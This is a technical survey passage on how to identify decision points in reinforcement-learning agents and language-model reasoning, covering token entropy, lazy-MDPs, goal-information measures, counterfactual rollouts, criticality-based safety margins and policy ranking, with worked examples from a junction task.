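A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Seen as an agent, its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the probability it gives to each token in its vocabulary. (An agent built on such a model also acts in whole turns, which can be critical in their own right.)

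Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B work through problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy at more than a million positions in its written reasoning. At just over half of them, entropy was below 0.01, meaning the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropies, while word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total and the highest-entropy tokens are mainly transition words.

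Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions forking tokens, because the reasoning may branch there. To test the idea, they used one decoding temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, because raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

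This result is expected if the forks are real choices, but part of it would appear even if they were not. Lowering the temperature has no effect where the next token is already certain, and raising it can only cause mistakes where just one token can complete a word. So the experiment shows that the model needs some randomness in sampling at high-entropy positions, but not that any particular one of those positions affects the answer.

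The larger experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and the result is normally used to update the model on every token in the response. Wang and colleagues updated the model on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests, in per cent, and the gain on AIME 2025, in percentage points.

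| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 11.0 |

The benefit grows with model size and is close to zero for the smallest model. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. For the two larger models, training on the top 10% of tokens gave slightly worse results than training on the top 20%.

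There is little evidence from models outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Training on forking tokens then beat training on all tokens, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that they consider the result less convincing.

The 8B result also looks less notable when compared with a random baseline. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3-8B on a random 20% of its tokens and kept 97.8% of the score from full training. In a separate set of runs, the average score was 34.4 with high-entropy tokens alone, 34.4 with all tokens and 33.7 with random ones, differences well within the variation between runs. On AIME, training on high-entropy tokens gave the lowest score of the three. At least at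 8B, then, the fact that a fifth of the tokens is enough is weak evidence that entropy matters. The failure of the low-entropy 80% is better evidence, as are the gains at 14B and 32B.

Even those results are about learning. A token that already has nearly all the probability can hardly become more likely, so it contributes little to an update, whatever its role in the argument. High-entropy tokens are where the model's behaviour can still change, but its choices there do not necessarily determine the answer.

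### Why the two readings differ

J's entropy of 0.67 nats happens to be almost exactly Wang and colleagues' cut-off. It is the lowest value in the junction task at α = 1, where it indicates a critical state, but in a language model's reasoning it would be high enough to indicate a fork.

For the maximum-entropy agent, the training objective ties entropy to action values, so an analyst can infer one from the other. Wang and colleagues used no entropy bonus, and most of their model's entropy pattern was in place before reinforcement learning began. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy at the end of training still overlapped by more than 86% with those of the original Qwen3-14B model. That model had learned to predict text, where spelling and grammar often leave only one possible continuation. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that robot-control policies often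 draw each action from a bell curve of preset width, in which case entropy is the same at every step and neither reading applies.

Whether confidence marks a decision also depends on how many of the alternatives are bad. On an empty road, most small movements of the wheel are harmless, so it is unusual for a driving agent to commit to one action. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense in context, so it commits almost all the time. If it has written "howe", its choice of the next token has very low entropy because "ver" is almost certain, and a random token would do real damage. This is a critical state by Huang and colleagues' definition, but hardly anyone would call finishing the word a decision.

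High entropy can itself have several causes:

- The agent may be indifferent. When no other cars are near, it hardly matters whether a self-driving car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give a case from text, where a model hesitates between "company" and "company's" and the meaning is nearly the same.
- The model may not have settled a question that has a right answer. Pang and colleagues' model, comparing figures in a company's reports, wavers between "2024" and "2023" as the year that one of them refers to.
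- There may be several good routes. A geometry problem might yield equally well to coordinates or to similar triangles, and the next hundred lines depend on which one the model starts with.
- The training objective may reward randomness, as with the steering commands beyond the limit. A high α has the same effect in every state.

In the junction task, entropy is nearly the same for indifference and for a choice between good routes. At α = 1, it is 1.05 nats in C2, where *left* and *right* lead to the same cell, and 1.04 at J if both roads are worth 8.1, although those roads lead to different prizes. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what follows each action.

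Duplicate actions cause the same problem. A second action at J with the same effect as *right* would raise the entropy there from 0.67 to 1.07 nats without adding a real option. Synonyms in a language model's vocabulary constantly raise entropy in this way.

### How much does token entropy tell us?

High-entropy tokens seem to include most of a model's strategic choices, along with many tokens that have little to do with planning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies planning tokens by their function, as the phrases that set out the strategy of a solution. More than half of these have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve planning. Many of the others vary only in phrasing.

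Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate out one source of the excess. At each position, a model may write a connective such as "so" or go straight to some content, such as a number. If s is the total probability of the connectives, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(connective or content) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

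Suppose a model gives "so" and "thus" a probability of 25% each and the number "12" the remaining 50%. The entropy is 1.04 nats, but the content part is zero because "12" is the only number the model might write. At another position, the model is certain to write a number and is evenly split between "12" and "7", so the entropy is only 0.69 nats. Ranking the positions by entropy therefore puts the choice of connective above the choice of answer.

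In the mathematics-trained and distilled models that Papamichalis and Ruane measured, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. But they also found that different connectives, such as "but" and "so", tend to lead to different content. In a small reasoning model, knowing which connective came up gave 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it, more than a fair coin toss gives. These results come from models of at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the 32B model on which forking tokens gave their largest gains.

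Other researchers have tried to use entropy to shorten a model's reasoning, but they disagree about whether to keep the high-entropy parts or the low-entropy ones. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares both methods with random selection, using six models from three families. Selecting whole sentences for high or low entropy was never significantly better than selecting them at random. Keeping individual low-entropy tokens helped in mathematics, but mainly because digits have low entropy and the answer depends on them.

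These results are evidence against using entropy to measure how much information a passage holds, but they are weaker evidence about whether entropy marks decisions. Once a model has written "suppose n is even" and worked through the consequences, the rest of the text records the choice, so deleting the sentence may have little effect even if the choice determined everything after it.

A better test is to change a token and see whether the answer changes. In *TIDE*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) labelled the pivotal tokens in 500 successful solutions, which contained 412,000 tokens, in two ways. In the first, a large language model marked the pivotal tokens. In the second, they masked or resampled each token and counted it as pivotal if the new solution reached a different outcome. They then scored tokens by how far the model's probabilities had moved from a reference model's, with and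 without multiplying by entropy.

About 15% of all tokens were pivotal. Among the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, 55% were pivotal when the score left out entropy and 72% when it included entropy. Entropy clearly adds information, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how well it identifies pivotal tokens by itself. Their training results also suggest that entropy is useful. On AIME 2024, a 7B model scored 36% with either equal or random token weights, 39% with weights based on entropy alone, and 43% with the combined score. Entropy beat a random baseline in this test, unlike in Li and colleagues' comparison, but the two studies used different models and ways of weighting tokens.

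Low-entropy tokens can also matter a great deal. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that "but" and "however" sometimes appear with very low entropy even though they turn the reasoning in a new direction. This is consistent with the high average entropy that Wang and colleagues found for "however", because entropy is measured at each position in the text and the same word can appear at both high- and low-entropy positions. If the preceding sentence has made an objection inevitable, the model will write "however" with near certainty.

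Chen and colleagues therefore average entropy over several consecutive tokens, because they expect uncertainty at a real decision point to last longer than one word. Windows of four to eight tokens identified the critical points in the reasoning better than single tokens did, while windows of 16 to 32 made them harder to distinguish. Averaging reduces the noise from punctuation and synonyms, but it doesn't help find decisions where the model is confident throughout.

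A model can be confident when it makes a mistake. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model outputs, in the middle of a proof and with almost no entropy, the claim that 37 is divisible by 4. Among tokens that departed strongly from the reference model, 67% of those with low entropy were wrong, compared with 23% of those with high entropy. It makes sense to give these low-entropy tokens little credit in training, but someone investigating a wrong answer would want to check them early.

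Several groups now use entropy only to choose candidates. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, discard the tokens with the lowest entropy, then replace each remaining one and measure how much the sentence and the model's next predictions change. Pang and colleagues take the positions with the highest entropy, substitute other likely tokens, and keep a position only if enough of the resulting rollouts end in a different answer. Testing candidates this way removes "company" and "company's" from the list, but it misses the false claim about 37 because entropy there is too low for the position to be tested.

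## When does the agent depart from a default?

On one view, a decision is a departure from what would have happened anyway. A commuter who drives home by the usual road hardly decides anything at the junctions, but one who turns off to visit a friend does. An analyst can apply this idea to an agent by comparing its behaviour with a default policy, such as acting at random or ignoring the goal. The result depends heavily on which default the analyst picks.

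### Paying to take control

Jacq and colleagues build the comparison into the task by giving the agent one extra action, the lazy action, which lets the default policy act for the current step. Every other action counts as taking control, and they subtract a penalty η (eta) from its reward. They call the result a lazy-MDP. It is still a Markov decision process (MDP), so standard learning algorithms work on it unchanged.

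Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking control with action a, after subtracting the penalty for this step and for any later steps at which the agent takes control. If the agent is lazy, the default policy draws the action and the agent saves η. Being lazy is therefore worth the average Q under the default, plus η, and the best agent takes control only where

max over a of Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a) with a drawn from the default] > η

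The left-hand side is the lazy-gap. When the default is uniformly random, the lazy-gap has the same form as Huang and colleagues' best-minus-mean measure. The numbers differ because the Q-values here account for later penalties and the default's actions in later states.

In the junction task, suppose the default picks *left*, *right* or *stay* at random and η is 0.5. In R2, taking control and leaving brings 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. A lazy agent leaves with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses a step, so its value V satisfies V = (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 0.9 × V, which gives 9.52. Laziness wins by a hair. Working back through the other cells gives this table:

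| Cell | Value of taking control | Value of being lazy | Lazy-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 4.78 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| C2 | 5.66 | 5.87 | 0.29 |
| J | 6.85 | 5.84 | 1.51 |
| R1 | 8.07 | 8.16 | 0.41 |
| R2 | 9.50 | 9.52 | 0.48 |

The agent takes control only at J. Excluding the penalty, its return from C1 averages 5.40, compared with 3.97 for the random default and 6.56 for the optimal policy. Controlling that one step closes about 55% of the gap between the random default and the optimal policy.

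The penalty η determines how many decision points there are. Jacq and colleagues derive the two limits between which an agent controls some states but not all. In the junction task, these are about 0.27 and 1.94. The agent takes control in every cell below the lower limit and in none above the upper one. J is the only controlled cell over a wide range of η, from 0.48 to 1.94. But the lazy-gap still rises along the corridor, as best minus worst does. If the prize were 11 instead of 10, the agent would also take control in R2 at η = 0.5.

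### Lazy agents in grid worlds and Atari games

Jacq and colleagues' first test is a grid with three rivers and slippery bridges, where the reward is −100 for falling into the water and 1 for reaching the goal. They used a default that was random on the bridges and already optimal everywhere else, so the agent had nothing to correct except on the bridges. The lazy-gap was positive only there. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the method can find the bridges unaided.

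A second grid world, with a uniformly random default, is a fairer test. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and only the treasure gives a reward. As Jacq and colleagues raised η from 0.008 to 0.05, the set of controlled states shrank to those where the agent passes from one room to another and those near the treasure.

They also compared the lazy-gap with the action gap and with best minus worst in this task. The lazy-gap picked out taking the key, going through the doors and reaching the treasure. The action gap was about equally high all along the best route, while best minus worst mostly reflected closeness to the reward. They did not include best minus mean, the measure most similar to the lazy-gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalties contribute.

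In Atari games, again with a random default, the agent appears to take control at sensible times. In Breakout, it takes over just before the paddle has to meet the ball. In Bowling, it takes over while aiming and returns to the default once the ball is rolling and no action can affect it. Jacq and colleagues judged this by eye from selected stretches of play.

The scores are more informative about how few steps need control. Jacq and colleagues trained lazy agents on six games that are hard to explore, with six values of η, and compared them with DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent. In Gravitar, a lazy agent came close to DQN's score while controlling fewer than 10% of its steps. In Zaxxon, one reached 80% of DQN's score while controlling under 30% of its steps, and in Private Eye, one beat DQN while controlling 20%. Each figure is an average over only three training runs. DQN's score may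 also be easy to match in Gravitar and Private Eye, where rewards are rare.

In Frostbite, a low penalty doubled DQN's score. This helped the agent but complicates the analysis, because the penalty changed what the agent learned. Jacq and colleagues showed why in a smaller experiment, adding an apple worth 0.1 to the key-and-treasure grid. Ordinary agents mostly settled for the apple. With η = 0.03, the agent kept acting randomly where doing so lost little reward, and so eventually found the treasure. A lazy-MDP therefore shows where a newly trained agent takes control, but the same states may not have been important to an existing agent's behaviour. For an existing agent, the analyst can subtract the default's average Q-value from the highest Q-value, with both calculated without penalties.

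### How the default changes the answer

In the junction task, the lazy-gap depends heavily on the default. The table gives its value in each cell under five defaults, all with η = 0.5.

| Default | C1 | C2 | J | R1 | R2 | Takes control in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random over all three actions | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.51 | 0.41 | 0.48 | J |
| Coin toss between left and right | 0 | 0 | 2.05 | 0 | 0 | J |
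| Always left | 0 | 0 | 4.10 | 0 | 0 | J |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no cell |
| Always stay | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.45 | every cell |

The coin-toss default identifies junctions most clearly. It never includes a wasted step, so the agent doesn't depart from it at all in the corridor cells. If the default is standing still, every step is a departure, so every cell counts as a decision, and J ranks only third. An engineer studying a robot that sometimes freezes might still want exactly this list.

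If the default is "always right", it already contains the decision, so J disappears from the list. The same happens when a company trains a new agent from an old one and uses the old one as the default. The comparison shows what the new agent changed, and any good decision it inherited has a gap of zero. Jacq and colleagues accurately describe the controlled states as those that explain the difference in performance between the two policies. They recommend a random default as the simplest choice because it requires no knowledge of the task, but suggest a known, imperfect policy for complex tasks in which a random default would force the agent to take control too often.

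The low-entropy criterion turns out to be a special case. The usual measure of how far a policy π departs from a default π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ over a of π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

which is zero when the two agree. Against a uniform default over n actions, it equals ln n minus the policy's entropy. For the softmax agent with α = 1, that is 0.43 nats at J and 0.05 in C2, so a low-entropy state is simply one where the agent departs from acting at random. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, make the same connection for training: penalising divergence from a uniform default amounts to rewarding entropy.

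A uniform default can show departures even when the agent acts the same way everywhere. If the agent in the junction task always goes right, its divergence from uniform is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, in all five cells. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, object to uniform defaults for this reason. If the goal lies north or east of every cell, half the actions are never relevant, but ruling them out still adds to the divergence from a uniform default at every step. They instead use the agent's average behaviour across states as the default. The agent that always goes right then scores zero in every cell, which removes the false alarms in the corridor but also means that J is no longer detected.

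The analyst also has to choose what the default policy can observe. Tirumala and colleagues point out that if a learned default has all the agent's information, the best default is a copy of the agent, and no departures remain. They therefore hide some information from the default, such as the task or part of the robot's surroundings, and this choice determines what the departures show. Hiding the obstacles shows where the robot steers around them, while hiding the goal shows where its action depends on the goal.

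### Decisions that depend on the goal

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, hide the goal. They train an agent on many goals, such as different target squares in a maze, and tell it the goal G at the start of each episode. The default is what the agent would do if it did not know which goal it had:

π₀(a|s) = Σ over g of p(g) π(a|s, g)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g. The agent then maximises its reward minus β times its divergence from this default, so it pays for using the goal in much the same way as a lazy agent pays for taking control. Goyal and colleagues call the states where it still uses the goal, despite the charge, decision states.

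Averaged over the goals, the divergence equals the mutual information between action and goal, given the state:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G)

The mutual information between action and goal is the entropy of the action when the goal is unknown, minus its entropy when the goal is known. Suppose that in each episode of the junction task only one of the two prizes gives a reward, with equal probability, and the agent knows which. It always turns towards the right prize, so at J the first term is ln 2, the second is zero, and the difference is 0.69 nats. In C1 and C2, an agent that chooses between *left* and *right* by coin toss also has an action entropy of 0.69 nats, but its choice doesn't depend on the goal, so the two terms are equal and the difference is zero.

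Goal information thus distinguishes indifference from a choice between destinations, which entropy alone can't do. It also identifies a junction whose two roads are worth the same on average, which the measures based on action values miss. However, it only works if the agent has several goals. In the original junction task the agent has only one, so its actions carry no information about the goal in any state.

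The idea goes back to *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010), which defined relevant goal information as the amount of information an agent has to maintain about its goal. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), van Dijk and Polani looked for the states where an agent has to take in new goal information to select its next action. They treated these states as subgoals and used them to divide a policy into reusable parts.

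Goyal and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the foot and the goal may be at either end of the crossbar. They say that only the junction is a decision state. But their formula for the default policy, π₀, applied literally, makes every cell of the crossbar a decision state too, because an agent in the right arm that had the left goal would turn round. The formula gives the left goal its full weight even where an agent with that goal would never be. Tirumala and colleagues' version avoids this by weighting each task by its probability given the history so far. Once the agent has turned right, that turn already identifies the goal, so the remaining steps are no longer departures from the default.

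For large tasks, Goyal and colleagues use an approximation. One network, the encoder, turns the state and the goal into a short code, and a second network picks the action from the state and the code. The goal can affect the action only through the code, so the action can't contain more information about the goal than the code does. They penalise the code's divergence from a fixed bell-curve distribution. A high divergence therefore shows that the code contains some information about the goal, though the second network may not use it.

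### Do decision states help an agent explore?

Goyal and colleagues mainly tested whether the method helps agents in unfamiliar mazes. In one task, the agent had to find an object in one of nine connected rooms. After training in small rooms, it succeeded 81% of the time in medium rooms and 61% in large ones, compared with 56% and 36% for a standard agent that was given the goal. The same network without the information penalty reached 44% and 24%, so the improvement came from the penalty rather than the architecture.

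They then used the decision states to guide exploration. They froze the encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states with high goal information. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. In a maze of three rooms, the agent reached the goal 90% of the time, slightly less often than with two standard methods. With five rooms, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for a curiosity method and 0% for a bonus based only on how rarely a state had been visited.

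Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) later reimplemented InfoBot for *IR-VIC* and trained all the agents about ten times longer. In the five-room maze, agents with the plain bonus for rarely visited states now succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.8% for agents with a bonus from a random, untrained encoder and 79.1% for InfoBot. The original 0% therefore seems to reflect how long the agents trained more than what they knew about junctions. In a harder maze with six much larger rooms, InfoBot succeeded 90.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the plain bonus and 85.9% for a hand-made bonus for corners and doorways.

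Modhe and colleagues' own method reached 92.9% there. It replaces the external goal with an option, a course of behaviour that the agent devises and learns without any reward. The agent picks an option at the start and tries to end in a state that reveals its choice. States where the action depends heavily on the option serve as decision states. This extends the idea to agents with no assigned goals, but the method is sensitive to the size of the penalty. When they set the penalty too high, the agent sometimes learned no options, and the score was zero in every state.

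InfoBot's advantage in unfamiliar mazes also shrank in a later test. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Goyal, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) repeated the object-finding task with a limit of 500 steps. InfoBot succeeded 46% of the time in medium rooms and 22% in large ones, about the same as a standard agent, which scored 40% and 24%. Success at exploration is weak support for the definition of a decision state if an untrained encoder does as well. But none of this refutes the definition, since a state can be a real decision point without being a useful target for exploration.

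### When experts disagree

In the hypotension study, Zhang and colleagues had only a record of what doctors did, with no simulator and no goals to vary. The default in such a case is the treatment nearly every doctor would give a patient in that condition, and the study's decision points are the states with no such treatment.

Everything then depends on which patients count as similar. Zhang and colleagues started with 111 features per patient and kept the 20 most useful for predicting treatment. They measured the similarity of two patient states x and x′ as

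k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ (x − x′)‖²)

where w holds a weight for each feature and ⊙ multiplies each difference by its weight. They chose the weights that best predicted what the doctors did, and counted two states as neighbours if their similarity was at least 0.95. A feature that explains the doctors' choices thus gets a large weight, and patients who differ in it stop being neighbours. The disagreement that survives is the part that the record can't explain.

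They applied the same principle when they grouped the decision points. They split a group if the patients in it who got different treatments also differed clearly in some feature. They also split groups that patients often left and re-entered within three steps, because a planning algorithm could use such loops to postpone a patient's outcome indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues used the 33 groups to compute a treatment policy under each of three definitions of reward, one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on estimated mortality, and one on survival. All three policies largely resembled what the doctors did. Their estimated scores on records held back for testing were −0.93 or −0.94, compared with −1.11 for the doctors. This improvement is tentative because the scores come without error margins and the estimate gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment matches the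 new policy, which cut the effective sample from 3,884 to about 1,900. The policies resemble the doctors' decisions partly because the planner could choose only treatments with enough precedents.

The more convincing result is that doctors could go through the policy group by group and say whether a recommendation made sense or might reflect a hidden cause. Hidden causes are a serious problem for this criterion because when one doctor gives fluids and another doesn't, the second may have noticed something at the bedside that was never recorded. They may both be following the same rule, in which case the apparent decision point is a result of missing data.

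The filter makes the opposite error when all the doctors agree. If every doctor gives a collapsing patient drugs to raise the blood pressure, the filter discards that state, however much depends on the treatment. Zhang and colleagues have a sound reason to discard it, since records in which nobody tried the alternative can't support a recommendation. But the state still matters to anyone who wants to know which choices keep patients alive. It is like J under the default "always right", except that the default here is the medical profession's usual practice.

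### Keeping to the default on purpose

An agent may choose the same action as the default because its goal or values favour that action. Goyal and colleagues (2019) compare their agent to a driver who turns by habit at a familiar intersection on the way to work and must override the habit to go somewhere else. Suppose nine trips in ten are to work. The divergence from the default is then ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, on a trip to work and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, on any other. By the divergence on a single trip, the driver hardly decides anything on the way to work, even though a different destination would have led to a different turn.

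The average over trips is 0.33 nats at the intersection, whatever today's destination is. The average is therefore better for locating decision points, while the figure for a single trip shows whether the driver departed from habit that day. An analyst who reports only the single-trip figure will miss decisions that agree with the default.

A lazy-gap of zero can mean either that the agent prefers the default action or that it is indifferent between actions. Comparing gaps under more than one default distinguishes these cases. Under "always right", the gap is zero at both J and C1. Under "always left", it is 4.1 at J but still zero at C1, so the agent prefers going right at J and is indifferent at C1.

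In the 2020 design by Goyal and colleagues, the agent chooses whether to look at its goal, using a probability computed from its surroundings alone. The log therefore records a look even when the agent then does what it would have done anyway. In mazes, 76% of the looks came near junctions or doorways, compared with 60% for InfoBot. InfoBot reads the goal at every step, so if all those readings count, 60% is just the share of time it spends near these places, and 76% is only a moderate concentration. Looking also does not prove that the goal affected the action. A test of that would be to give the agent a different goal in the same place and see whether it turned the other way.

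## What happens when the action is replaced?

Action values and entropies come from the agent's own networks, which may be wrong. An analyst who can rerun the environment can test an action more directly by returning the agent to a state, making it do something else and observing what follows. This is slower than using the network's output, but it measures the consequences instead of predicting them.

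### Forcing an alternative

The analyst saves the state, runs rollouts of each action from it, and compares the average returns or any other relevant feature of the runs. In the version of the junction task where both roads are worth 8.1, one rollout of each is enough to show that they end at different prizes. The measures based on action values don't detect this difference.

Most environments involve luck. If each rollout either succeeds or fails, with a success probability of p, then the standard error of the success rate over n rollouts is

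√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 rollouts and p = 0.5, the standard error of each action's estimate is 0.05. The standard error of the difference between two actions is larger, about 0.07, so a gap of less than about 0.14 could easily be noise. Resolving a gap of 0.05 to the same standard requires 800 rollouts per action.

Testing every step of a long episode takes a lot of computation. For an episode of 1,000 steps with three actions, 100 rollouts of every action at every step means 300,000 rollouts. Each lasts 500 steps on average, for a total of 150 million steps. The analyst also runs 1,000 separate tests, so a 5% significance level would flag about 50 steps even if no action mattered anywhere. It makes sense to shortlist steps with a measure that needs little computation, then retest the highest scorers with fresh rollouts.

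The original action needs fresh rollouts too. If an analyst picks a run because it failed, and the failure was partly bad luck, almost any replacement will seem to help. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing the failures of tool-using agents, controls for this with a "paired placebo", which replays the agent's own action at the same step, through the same procedure, and then lets the agent continue.

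Forcing an agent to take a different action is more informative for some agents than for others. F and colleagues forbade the original action at each state of a run and found the method most useful on a mixture of good and bad runs from an agent still in training. A fully trained agent's runs are nearly all equally good, and for such agents the researchers suggest replacing actions only at the few most critical states of a single run.

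### Measured criticality

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this test into a definition. Their "true criticality" is the expected loss if the agent acts at random for n steps, starting at step t, and then goes back to its policy:

c(t, n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return with n random actions from step t]

The random actions are uniform and may happen to match the policy's choice. For a policy that always takes the best action, c(t, 1) equals the best-minus-mean measure computed with correct values. Larger values of n add something new, as the junction task shows for the agent that always goes right:

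| Cell | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| C2 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 1.96 |
| J | 1.64 | 2.22 | 2.48 |
| R1 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| R2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

With two or three random actions, C2 scores high because the agent may reach J while it is still acting at random. This early warning is useful to a supervisor, but someone trying to locate the decision should keep n at 1, because larger values make C2 look almost as important as the junction.

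Grushin and colleagues measured criticality in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, using two agents per game, trained with the algorithms A3C and APE-X. They tested one time step in each of 1,000 episodes per agent, with six values of n from 1 to 32. They repeated the random trials at least ten times, continuing until the estimated error fell to 0.2 reward units. They ignored rewards more than 459 steps ahead, which at a discount factor of 0.99 should omit about 1% of the effect. The measurements took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

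That is far too slow for live supervision, so Grushin and colleagues calibrate a faster proxy against the measurements. The proxy is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values or, for A3C, between its highest and lowest log-probabilities. Because high proxy values are rare, the researchers choose only half of the test steps at random and select the other half to cover the proxy's whole range. For each proxy value and each number n of random actions, they estimate a loss that should exceed the true criticality 95% of the time. The safety margin is the largest n for which this loss stays within the user's tolerance.

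On held-out data, the bound was correct in 93% to 100% of cases, close to the intended 95%, even though the proxy was weak. Many steps with high proxy values had a true criticality near zero, and in Pong the A3C agent's proxy underrated some important situations even though the agent played almost perfectly. A poor proxy makes the margins overcautious, but calibration keeps their error rate roughly within the intended limit.

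In Beamrider, the margins shrank before the agent lost a life. With a tolerance of 0.5, the A3C agent's margin averaged 3.1 random actions over the game, but only 0.5 random actions one step before a death. The proxy at that step was among the highest 5% of all values in 47% of the A3C agent's deaths and 22% of APE-X's. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of the decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. That is optimistic, since they did not test a supervisor, and one step before a death may be too late to prevent it.

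The definition can miss serious mistakes when the policy itself is bad. If the agent is about to destroy itself anyway, random actions do little further harm, so the true criticality is low. In the junction task, the faulty agent that stays in R1 forever gets a criticality of −6 there, because a single random action would free it two times out of three. Large negative scores therefore deserve as much attention as large positive ones, since an analyst who looks only for the positive ones will overlook this agent's worst mistake.

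### Muting many decisions at once

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) mute many decisions in the same run rather than testing each step separately. Muting a decision means replacing the policy's action with a default, usually a repeat of the previous action. When a run first reaches a state, the program randomly chooses whether to mute it, with a fixed probability of muting (20% in most tasks), and keeps that choice if the agent returns there. It then records whether the whole run passed a test, such as reaching a certain score.

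To work out which mutings caused the failures, they borrow from software testing. Fault localisation runs a program on many tests and ranks each line of code by how strongly its execution goes with failure. For a policy, the question is how strongly muting a state goes with failure. One of the standard formulas, Ochiai's, then becomes

(failed runs that muted the state) / √(all failed runs × all runs that muted the state)

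Suppose 100 runs visit a state, 50 of them fail, and 20 of the 100 mute the state. If 18 of those 20 fail, the score is 0.57. If only 10 fail, which matches the overall failure rate, the score is 0.32.

Pouget and colleagues check the ranking by pruning the policy. They let it act only in the highest-ranked states, use the default everywhere else, and count how many states the policy must act in to recover 90% of its original performance. The table gives the results for their ranking and for a random one, in per cent.

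| Task | States restored, ranked | States restored, random | Steps using the policy, ranked | Steps using the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49 | 99 | 76 | 98 |
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| StarGunner | 40 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The ranking clearly beats chance at choosing states, although the ranked figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever of four formulas did best at each point. But the agent visits some states far more often than others. In StarGunner, the policy is needed in only 40% of the states but still chooses the action in 99% of the steps. In 13 of the 17 Atari games where pruning worked, the policy had to act in more than 80% of the steps. The results for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, are much better evidence that the policy is unnecessary in most steps.

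Pruning failed to recover 90% of the performance in six other Atari games. One reason is that the pruned agent takes the default action in any state that the ranking runs never reached. In Boxing, such states made up 75% of those it visited. To reduce the problem, Pouget and colleagues treat similar states as one, which they do in Atari by shrinking the picture to 18 by 14 pixels. For Breakout, they also tried recording only the positions of the ball and paddle. The policy then had to act in 41% of the steps instead of 54%.

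The study also compared a good CartPole policy with one whose training was stopped early, which earned less than half as much reward. The two policies chose the same action in about 80% of the most important tenth of states and in about 64% of states overall. The agent seems to have learned the most important decisions first, so a list of the most important states may not show what makes one agent better than another.

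*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaces the fault-localisation formulas with a direct estimate of each decision's causal effect. It scores a decision by the expected return with the policy's action minus the expected return with a random one. In 20 grid worlds with pools of lava, pruning by this score worked about as well as pruning by fault localisation. This is partly to be expected, because fault localisation already experiments on the policy by muting decisions at random. The main difference is that fault localisation measures the effect of muting a decision while other decisions are muted too, whereas the causal score is defined with the rest of the policy intact.

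### Learning where randomness is harmless

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, to decide where to replace the agent's action with a random one. The trained agent stays fixed and counts as part of the mask's environment. The mask tries to minimise

|expected return with the mask − expected return without it|

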